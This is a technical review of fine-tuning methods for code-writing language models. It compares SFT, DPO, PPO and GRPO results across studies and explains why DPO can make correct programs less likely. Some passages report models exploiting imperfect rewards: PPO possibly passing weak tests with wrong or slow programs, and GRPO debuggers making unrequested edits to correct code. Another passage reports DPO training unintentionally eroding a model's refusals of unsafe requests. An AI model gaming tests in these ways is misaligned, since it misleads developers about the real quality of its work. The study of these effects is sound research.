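| Less complex than baseline | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Shorter than baseline | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in every row. On correctness it scored highest or tied for highest with all six models, gaining 1.0 to 6.2 points, while DPO alone ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.6. The two studies gave SFT different material, which may explain why Miao and colleagues seemed to find the reverse. Yin and colleagues trained small models on programs from people and much larger models, so SFT could teach them something new, whereas Miao and colleagues trained each model on its own correct programs, which it could already write. DPO in Yin and colleagues' study also had only off-policy pairs to learn from. The results suggest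 using SFT when better programs are available to copy, and DPO when only the model's own attempts are available.

The case for adding DPO after SFT is clearest for length, because DPO raised the share of shorter programs in all six models. It also raised the share of faster programs in five of the six. These shares leave out programs that fail, and DPO sometimes produced more of those. Yin and colleagues also counted the problems for which at least one of five programs was both correct and faster than the baseline. By this measure, DPO raised four models' scores by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500, but lowered Magicoder's from 21.0% to 18.4%. On the equivalent measure for complexity, SFT alone did better than SFT followed by DPO in five of the six models.

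Yin and colleagues also combined the two losses in a single stage, with a weight that shifts from SFT towards DPO as the chosen program becomes more likely. In five of six models, this produced correct and faster programs for more problems than SFT followed by DPO did. Its correctness matched that of SFT alone in two models and was lower in the other four.

The complexity measurements also raise doubts. Every program has at least one path through it, so average complexity should never be below 1. Yet the chosen programs in the training data averaged 0.55, and the Qwen model trained with the combined loss averaged 0.63. The tool probably gave scripts that define no functions a score of zero. If so, the models partly learned to avoid defining functions, which few programmers would consider an improvement in larger projects.

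To check the measures for complexity and length, Yin and colleagues had ten professional software engineers compare 702 of the models' programs with baseline solutions. The engineers agreed with the tools in 94.6% of comparisons for complexity and 96.0% for length. They judged whether a program was simpler or more concise, not whether they would rather maintain it. The results therefore confirm that the tools roughly measure complexity and length on short contest problems, but they don't show how much programmers value those properties compared with others, such as clear names or helpful comments.

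## Results against PPO on programming problems

DPO and RFT are simpler to run than PPO, so they are the better choice if they match its results. In an early comparison on contest problems, DPO did much worse than PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, fine-tuned Code Llama, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and then continued training with PPO, DPO or iterative DPO. In the PPO runs, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, without a learned reward model.

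### Contest problems with Code Llama

The harder of the two benchmarks was CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, which the team scored with a measure called 10@1k. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs. The evaluator runs them on the public tests in the problem description and submits ten of those that pass to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if at least one of the ten passes. The 34-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

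| | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The DPO model solved no problems, even with 1,000 tries at each. After a single pass over its preference pairs, it wrote many meaningless snippets. The loss allows this because it does not directly constrain responses that appear in no pair. Iterative DPO did not collapse completely, but it lost most of what SFT had achieved. PPO also beat AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system that scored 16.4%, although AlphaCode was slightly ahead on the validation problems.

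On APPS, which sorts its problems into three levels of difficulty, the measure was pass@5:

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B**, SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| **13B**, SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| **34B**, SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
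| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every size and level. PPO's gains grew with model size. PPO scored slightly below SFT at 7 billion parameters, gained 1.0 to 2.8 points at 13 billion, and more than doubled the competition-level score at 34 billion. The 7B and 13B models had fairly similar pass rates after SFT, so a scarcity of rewards for correct solutions can't fully explain the 7B result.

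### How the set-up disadvantaged DPO

DPO's pairs for CodeContests were all off-policy, since they were built from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, while PPO trained on programs from its own policy. A separate test on APPS with the 13B model suggests that this matters a great deal. DPO's average pass@5 was 0.24% when the reference model was the pretrained Code Llama, and 12.8% when it was a model that had already gone through SFT and so was closer to the programs in the pairs. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1% in the same two conditions. Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT on the chosen responses first is therefore essential with data like this. Even with SFT first, DPO only matched SFT alone, whose scores at the three levels imply an average of about 12.7%.

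Iterative DPO on APPS used the model's own programs to avoid the problem, but probably succeeded only in part. The model wrote five programs per problem, and if none passed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen program. After SFT, the 34B model solved only 10.1% of interview-level test problems in five tries. If the training problems were about as hard for it, roughly nine in ten at that level needed a solution from the dataset. The two programs in such a pair differ in style as well as correctness, so training can reduce the loss by favouring the dataset's style. More samples per problem would have supplied more correct programs from the model itself, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

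PPO also learned from more of its own attempts. It made 16 passes over the problems, sampling new programs throughout, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. The team limited DPO to one pass over its pairs because training had made the model worse. Poor tuning of $\beta$ does not seem to explain the decline, since values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave the 13B model averages between 12.0% and 12.6%, all just below SFT. The team also tried several batch sizes but lists only one learning rate.

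The tests may have favoured PPO. He and colleagues estimate that most programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, although Xu and colleagues call feedback from the tests nearly perfect. He and colleagues also found that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests have the right logic but are too slow for the human-written tests. PPO trained directly against tests like these, and the benchmarks used the same kind of tests, so part of its gain may come from programs that pass but are wrong or too slow.

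Xu and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a single round of DPO on programs the model didn't write, but weaker evidence against DPO in general. When Miao and colleagues built pairs entirely from each model's own programs, DPO raised all twelve of their scores. Xu and colleagues also didn't run RFT, so their experiments don't show whether filtering the model's own samples would have come closer to PPO.

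### PPO's dependence on tuning

PPO itself did badly until Xu and colleagues made three changes to it. The table adds them one at a time, again for the 34B model:

| | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests pass@1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
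| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Untuned PPO cut the score on introductory problems by more than half, to 16 points below iterative DPO's. A team that didn't go on to tune PPO would have concluded that DPO was the better method.

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it recovered nearly all of the lost performance. GRPO includes a similar step. Larger batches make each gradient estimate less noisy. The last change slowly updates the reference model towards the policy, so the KL penalty does not keep a much-improved policy close to its starting point. Iterative DPO similarly replaces the reference model after each round.

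Tuning also changed PPO's effect on coverage. Untuned PPO raised pass@10 on CodeContests from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered pass@1k, the same kind of narrowing that Strozzi found with repeated rounds of RFT. With all three changes, pass@1k rose from 12.0% to 21.4%. RL therefore does not always reduce coverage when it improves reliability, at least when the starting model is weak.

### One code base and one reward model

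Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) later compared the methods with some of these differences removed, in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*. They reimplemented the main methods in one code base and started each from the same 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after SFT. They also built a harder benchmark than HumanEval and MBPP from 160 LeetCode weekly contest problems, dated between July 2022 and January 2024, with 100 tests for each. The scores are pass@1, with the model always choosing its most likely next token.

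| | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| RAFT | 76.9% | 71.3% | 17.8% |
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.7% | 23.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 78.1% | 74.8% | 23.8% |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| PPO, five responses per prompt | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| BOND | 80.8% | 75.2% | 30.0% |
| PF-PPO | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |

BOND, which has no RL loop, matched the better of the two ordinary PPO versions on all three benchmarks. This result is more convincing because the study aimed to promote a new variant of PPO. RAFT and BOND both imitate the best of several samples, yet RAFT was 12 points worse on LeetCode. RAFT only raises the probability of the best response, whereas BOND used a loss that combined two KL divergences and ran for four rounds, each time imitating the best samples of the latest model. The experiment does not separate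 the effect of the extra rounds from that of the loss.

DPO and standard PPO were about equal on HumanEval and MBPP. On LeetCode, DPO was 2.2 points behind PPO, a gap of three to four problems. The amount of data may partly explain this gap. DPO had 7,000 pairs for HumanEval and MBPP but only 400 for LeetCode, while PPO had 3,000 prompts for the first two benchmarks and 1,000 for LeetCode. IPO and KTO, the two DPO variants with different losses, scored within 1.2 points of DPO on every benchmark.

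The two ordinary PPO versions trained on the same number of programs, but one used a single program per prompt and the other used five per prompt, with a fifth as many prompts. The gain of 4.6 points on LeetCode therefore came from comparing several answers to the same problem, as GRPO does.

However, the feedback in this study came from a learned reward model, which makes mistakes that tests would catch. One problem asks for a fraction as a decimal, with any repeating digits in brackets. The reward model gave a high score to a program that turns 1/3 into 0(.3) instead of 0.(3), and a low score to a correct program that packed several operations into one line. RAFT trains the model to imitate whatever the reward model ranks highest, so its poor result is weak evidence about how RFT would perform with a good verifier.

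Zhang and colleagues designed PF-PPO to account for such mistakes. They found that the reward model was most reliable when its scores were very high or very low. The version of PF-PPO in the table therefore samples five programs per prompt and trains mainly on the top-ranked one and another chosen at random. A version that used only the top-ranked program scored 16.8% on LeetCode, barely above SFT, so PPO seems to need worse programs for contrast.

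It is unclear whether real tests would have changed the ranking. In the team's PPO runs on school mathematics, training with an exact check of the answer scored 82.1%, slightly below the 84.1% with a learned reward model. The team also reported each method's best score across five training epochs, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. One LeetCode problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smaller gaps in the table are not reliable.

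### Training on chat preferences

Developers often train on general preference data, in which a person or a model has compared two chat responses without running any code. Ivison and colleagues measured how this affects programming ability, starting from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and using five preference datasets. DPO trained the model directly on the pairs of responses, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Scores are averaged over HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the starting model's average was 45.1%.

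| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4% | 46.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| Nectar | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9% | 47.7% |

PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on average. It raised the starting score by an average of 1.3 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 1.6, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Much of DPO's decline came from Nectar alone. PPO may have avoided this decline because it trains on its own samples, so it never lowered the probability of text written by another model.

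The difference between DPO and PPO nearly disappeared with a newer starting model, Llama 3 8B. It scored 56.4% after SFT, 55.6% after DPO and 55.9% after PPO with a reward model of its own size. With a much larger reward model, PPO scored 55.0%. Neither method improved on the SFT score, so the choice of algorithm mattered less than the lack of feedback about code.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference labels, so Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and programming prompts to the UltraFeedback ones. Across four reward models, this changed TÜLU 2's coding score by between −3.0 and +1.1 points. With Llama 3, the coding score fell to 48.2%. More programming prompts evidently do not help much if the reward model cannot distinguish good programs from bad ones.

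### Comparisons with GRPO on reasoning models

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly use GRPO instead of PPO, and many of the models reason at length before answering. GRPO still usually outperforms DPO and RFT, but DPO no longer collapses when the model itself generates the preference pairs, and RFT sometimes outperforms GRPO.

The most closely matched comparison is on debugging. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained two Qwen3.5 models on 5,274 short Python programs, each with a one-line bug, and tested them on 1,205 others. The models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before writing the repaired program. The last row is for GRPO with a reward for small, accurate edits added to its test reward, and the scores in that row are averages of three runs.

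| | 4B, pass rate | 4B, lines edited | 9B, pass rate | 9B, lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.5% | 15.3 | 41.2% | 13.7 |
| RFT | 41.2% | 10.2 | 47.9% | 7.2 |
| DPO | 51.5% | 8.7 | 56.6% | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 13.8 | 63.9% | 11.9 |
| GRPO with edit reward | 55.3% | 3.0 | 62.5% | 3.0 |

DPO achieved 81% of GRPO's gain in pass rate with the smaller model and 68% with the larger one. RFT achieved 25% and 30%. Chaudhry found a similar weakness in single-round RFT on counting problems. GRPO led DPO by 3.6 and 7.3 points. These leads are probably real, because the pass rates of GRPO with the edit reward had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.9 points across runs.

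GRPO achieved its better results with fewer samples. For RFT and DPO, the starting model wrote 16 repairs for each training program, or about 84,000 in all. GRPO, with groups of six, used about 63,000. However, GRPO sampled from the model as it changed during training, while RFT and DPO used a single round of samples from the starting model. Zhan and colleagues did not test iterative DPO, which might have narrowed the gap.

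The data also gave DPO an advantage over plain GRPO. The team ranked each program's 16 repairs by test result and edit quality, then paired the best two with the worst two. Two repairs that both passed could therefore form a useful pair if one changed fewer lines. GRPO used only the test results, and in 43% to 46% of the starting models' groups of six, the repairs all passed or all failed.

This ranking probably explains much of why the DPO models made smaller edits. GRPO rewarded any program that passed, and its models kept rewriting lines unrelated to the bug. They also became more likely to change correct programs. The 4B model returned correct code unchanged 30.6% of the time before training, 30.6% after DPO and 19.3% after GRPO. When the GRPO reward included edit quality, the model left correct code unchanged 48.0% of the time, and its pass rate hardly changed. The unwanted edits therefore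 came from the reward, and anyone comparing GRPO with DPO should check that both receive the same information.

GRPO may also have benefited from longer reasoning. On the debugging test, every RL-trained model used its full reasoning budget on 79% to 100% of problems. With a higher limit and correct programs as input, the 9B model's average reasoning length rose from 9,234 tokens before training to 15,868 after GRPO. An RL loop can reinforce longer reasoning as it appears, whereas a single round of RFT or DPO trains only on reasoning of the lengths the starting model already produces.

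For a related task in the same study, Zhan and colleagues used SFT to train a second model to correct and trim proposed repairs. The training examples included reasoning written by a much larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also tried DPO, with the model's own samples and with DeepSeek's, but neither version beat SFT. This fits Yin and colleagues' experiments, where SFT did well because the model had better programs to copy.

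The evidence on writing contest programs from scratch is more limited. He and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on its own passing answers and also trained it with GRPO. The table shows the scores on their 105 test problems from LiveCodeBench. In the last row, GRPO used the weaker tests from the TACO collection instead of the team's own.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.5% | 56.2% |
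| RFT | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| GRPO | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| GRPO with weaker tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |

GRPO did better than RFT when both used the good tests, though it raised pass@1 by only about a point. With the weaker tests, its pass@10 was below RFT's. Better tests raised GRPO's pass@10 by 7.6 points, more than the 4.8-point gap between the two methods. The comparison is not fully matched. Each method used about 5,000 problems, but the team selected them differently, and RFT trained on only one response per problem.

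In the *Self-Distillation Zero* experiments, by contrast, RFT did better than GRPO on three of four contest scores. GRPO may have trained too briefly there, since it made only one pass over the questions, compared with two in the debugging study.

For faster code, the methods ranked in the same order as in the debugging study. *Afterburner* (2025) trained models to improve a program's efficiency over several rounds, using feedback from running it. After four rounds, GRPO ranked first, DPO second and SFT third on all four reported measures, with scores of 57.0, 51.7 and 48.3 on the first measure.

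These results support only a weaker form of the old ranking. They come mostly from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the advantage of RL may shrink as the starting model improves. In the debugging study, GRPO raised the pass rate of a 27-billion-parameter model by only 3.4 points, from 72.9% to 76.3%, compared with gains of 18.6 and 22.7 points for the smaller models. Zhan and colleagues did not train the 27B model with DPO or RFT, so it is unknown whether either would have matched GRPO's gain.

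## Why DPO can make a correct program less likely, and the repairs

DPO's loss can fall even while the correct program becomes less likely. This can easily happen with code, because a correct program and a wrong one often share nearly all their tokens.

### One bug among shared tokens

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to `n`, and the chosen program is:

```
def total(n):
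    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

The rejected program is the same except that it has `range(n)`, which stops one number too early. For `n = 5` it returns 10 instead of 15.

Call the shared beginning, up to `range(n`, $a$. The programs then differ in $d_w$, which is `+ 1)`, and $d_l$, which is `)`. After that they share an ending $e$. If $\Delta$ is the change in log-probability since the start of training, DPO's margin is

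$$\beta\left[\Delta(a) + \Delta(d_w \mid a) + \Delta(e \mid a, d_w)\right] - \beta\left[\Delta(a) + \Delta(d_l \mid a) + \Delta(e \mid a, d_l)\right]$$

The two $\Delta(a)$ terms cancel, so training on this pair does nothing to keep the beginning of the program likely. If the probability of `def total(n):` halved, the loss would stay the same.

Both programs end with the same lines, `s += i` and `return s`, but their terms do not cancel in the DPO loss because the model predicts them from different preceding text. Training raises the probability of these lines after the correct loop header and lowers it after the wrong one, although nothing is wrong with the lines themselves. The same parameters produce both predictions, so lowering one tends to lower the other. In a long program with an early bug, most of the tokens whose probability DPO lowers may be correct.

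Suppose the correct program starts with a log-probability of −20 and the wrong one with −19, and training moves them to −21 and −30. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are −0.1 and −1.1, so the margin is 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The wrong program has become about 60,000 times less likely, but the correct one has also become 2.7 times less likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

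The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost. The loss for this pair is the same whether those responses are correct programs with other variable names, programs with a new bug such as `range(n - 1)`, or text that is not code at all.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a single pair that prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

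| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO would find | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $p_1$ and $y_2$ probability $p_2$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (p_2/p_1)^\beta)$. This is at its minimum whenever $p_2 = 0$ and $p_1 > 0$, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving 90% of the probability to a response that nobody has judged. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

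The zero is an idealisation, because a language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Every program therefore has some probability under the reference model, and PPO can move to $y_3$ if it accepts a large penalty for departing from that model. If the reference log-probability of $y_3$ were −50, for example, putting 90% of the probability there would incur a penalty of about 4.5 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. The table shows only which policies minimise the loss. Training starts from the reference model and may never reach such a policy.

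But DPO's result in the example does not depend on the zero probability. In Yin and colleagues' example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the loss also reached its minimum while the preferred program became less likely. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, DPO raised the probability of one response that was in no preference pair from 0.11 to 0.23.

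Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy that shrinks the probabilities of all responses in the pairs by the same factor and distributes the freed probability over the other responses in any way.

When DPO pushes down a rejected response, the lost probability probably tends to concentrate on whichever token is already the most likely at each position. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) summarises this explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who call it the squeezing effect. The effect would help on prompts where the model's first choice is right, but on a prompt that the model usually gets wrong, the most likely token may well begin another mistake.

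One chosen program can become less likely without noticeably lowering the pass rate, which is the total probability of all correct programs. At a log-probability of −20, for example, the model writes that exact program only about twice in a billion tries. The pass rate can fall noticeably if most correct programs become less likely.

### Why similar responses fall together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the condition under which the chosen response falls. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step,

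$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is positive and depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when a step that raises one response also raises the other. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the downward push on the rejected response outweighs the upward push on the chosen one. With $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = 5$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$, the chosen response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both fall, and the gap still widens by $3C$.

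Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which makes this outcome more likely. They also proved, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows with the number of similar tokens in the two responses, although it can be small or negative for an individual token.

Interference between different pairs adds to the problem. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of the chosen response rose, that of the rejected one fell, and those of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs. Programs for unrelated problems share a lot of code, such as loop headers and return statements, so the same interference seems likely between them.

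Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though the loss decreases. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. With Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

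This happens because of how a model picks the next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and compares this with a similar list for each possible token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction found by subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No". This largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

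For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients and takes less compute because it needs no training step.

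Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on sets of 512 chat pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the sets with low scores it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, although in early 2024 Pal and colleagues had attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance.

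The formula suggests why. Two programs of equal length that differ in one token have nearly equal sums, so their score is close to zero. A longer rejected response adds more terms to $H_l$ and can raise the score well above zero. In the high-scoring chat pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. By this reasoning, `range(n)` against `range(n + 1)` is a risky pair but not the worst kind. A wrong program that contains most of the correct one and then adds more code would score higher.

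### Prose compared with code

Displacement often does little damage in ordinary chat, because if training makes one good answer less likely, an equally good paraphrase can take its place. Razin and colleagues note that DPO improves general instruction-following even though displacement is common.

In their experiment on refusals, the replacement was not as good. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were already refusals, so training made many refusals less likely, along with everything similar to them. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

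Correct programs should be more vulnerable to this problem than chat answers, because a small change to a correct program usually breaks it. If DPO shifts probability from `range(n + 1)` to `range(n - 1)`, the model becomes more likely to write valid Python that gives the wrong answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and several studies found that DPO lowered performance.

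The argument is an inference when applied to code, because Razin and colleagues traced the lost probability only for one-word answers and refusals. Xu and colleagues reported a score of 0% on CodeContests after DPO, which fits the argument, but their preference pairs came from a dataset instead of the model. There is also evidence against it. The lost probability could go to harmless replacements, such as the same program with a variable renamed throughout, and DPO raised all twelve pass rates in Miao and colleagues' experiments. Developers can use the log-probability of chosen programs as a warning sign, but they need pass rates on new problems to tell whether displacement has done any harm.

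### Changing the loss

Four repairs keep the preference pairs and change the loss. In the formulas below, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected programs.

The most common repair adds an SFT term for the chosen program, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty only when the chosen program has become less likely than under the reference model:

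$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0, -\hat r_w)\right)$$

DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected program's reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_w - f\,\hat r_l\right)$$

Bounded DPO (BDPO), from Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, mixes the policy's probability for the rejected program with the reference model's:

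$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_w - \beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The table shows each loss for the worked example, in which the correct program's log-probability falls from −20 to −21 and the wrong one's falls from −19 to −30.

| | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\alpha = 1$ | 20.693 | 21.313 |
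| DPOP, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.693 | 0.328 |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.709 |

With an SFT term, DPOP or BDPO, the change no longer reduces the loss at these settings. With DPO-Shift it still does.

The effect of **the SFT term** depends heavily on its weight, $\alpha$. In the worked example, the change would still reduce the loss if $\alpha$ were below 0.38. Cho and colleagues warn that the term can also be too strong. The DPO part raises the chosen program with strength $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the strength of the SFT part stays at $\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is at least ten times as strong from the start. In their test on a small set of chat data, it pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100%, far from the reference model.

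Keeping the chosen responses likely may not be enough. In November 2026 Yuan trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with DPO plus an SFT term on 549 pairs about company filings. Most of the chosen responses were long prose answers, and the rest were calls to software tools in JSON, a strict data format. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely.

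Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with exact formats, across eight training runs. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points at extracting three fields from a filing and by 3.5 points at JSON tool calls. But it fell by 30 points at naming one of five request categories, a task absent from the pairs. The tokens of the correct category names had become about a quarter as likely on average. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the study can't show how much the term helped, but it does show that a model can become less accurate on tasks outside the pairs while the log-probability of the chosen responses gives no sign of a problem.

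**DPOP** stops the chosen program from becoming less likely but does little to make it more likely. The penalty disappears once the program is back at its original probability, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. In a small test with four prompts and four responses each, Cho and colleagues found that DPOP barely changed the probability of one chosen response, and that both DPO and DPOP raised the probability of some responses that were in no pair.

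**DPO-Shift** multiplies the rejected program's term in the DPO loss by a factor $f$ below 1. Yang and colleagues proved that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)$ times the inner product of the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The extra change is an increase only if the inner product is positive, which it was for 71% of their chat pairs. The margin between chosen and rejected responses is usually smaller than after a DPO step, by an amount also proportional to $(1-f)$.

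On held-out chat data, a Llama 3 8B model trained with $f = 0.95$ had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower is better. Answer quality differed much less. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark on which another model grades answers out of 10, the DPO model scored 6.51 and the $f = 0.95$ model scored 6.44. Across fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.95, scores ranged from 6.12 to 6.74. With $f = 1.05$, which strengthens the push on the rejected response by 5%, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

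*ACPO* (2026), which introduces a rival method for models that process images and text, also tested DPO-Shift. DPO-Shift only partly prevented the chosen responses' rewards from falling, and those rewards levelled off at about half the gain that ACPO achieved.

**BDPO** limits how much training can gain by suppressing the rejected program. With $\lambda = 0.5$, driving that program's probability to zero widens the margin by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, whereas DPO has no limit. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen program more likely. Cho and colleagues proved that, for a single pair and steadily decreasing loss, the chosen program keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$ that probability can at most halve, so the 2.7-fold fall in the example could not happen.

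Cho and colleagues compared three of the repairs with DPO on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0% | 73.5% | 26.9% |
| DPOP | 26.5% | 72.5% | 29.0% |
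| BDPO | 27.2% | 74.3% | 30.0% |

BDPO scored highest in every column, 0.7 to 0.9 points above the next best. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking is tentative. Neither benchmark tests programming. Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on MT-Bench, where coding is only one of eight question categories. The case for using either repair on code therefore rests mainly on the mathematics of the loss.

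Another option is to replace the KL divergence in DPO's derivation, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) does with its SquaredPO loss. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.99% became even less likely in the second pass under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. Displacement under DPO therefore seems to worsen with each pass, which is another reason to stop training early.

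### Choosing pairs that differ more

Developers can also remove the pairs that cause displacement, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

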